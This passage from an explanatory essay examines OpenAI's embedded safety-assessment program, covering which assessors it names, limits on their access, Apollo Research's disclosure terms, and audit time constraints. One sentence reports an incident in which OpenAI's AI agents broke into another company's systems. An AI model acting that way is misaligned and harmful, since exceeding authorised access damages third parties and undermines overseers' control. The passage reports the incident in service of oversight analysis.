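OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, an AI safety researcher told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist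 yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. If an employee tells Apollo something it can't establish independently, Apollo may publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This safeguard is useful because readers at least learn that something is missing.

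The assessors will examine individual failures within their assigned subjects, but thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the check that matters for a release rule. The closest to this is a second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

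Access is also of little use to auditors without enough time. After the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An auditor in that position would benefit greatly from a log that already links each finding to its grades, transcripts and retests.

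None of these arrangements gives a business that uses system C the right to see the bank's file. The business would need a contract that gives it that right and requires the bank to report any critical finding it reopens. The bank can remove the working attack emails from the file, because they would help thieves, and leave in the version numbers, grades, dates and retest results.
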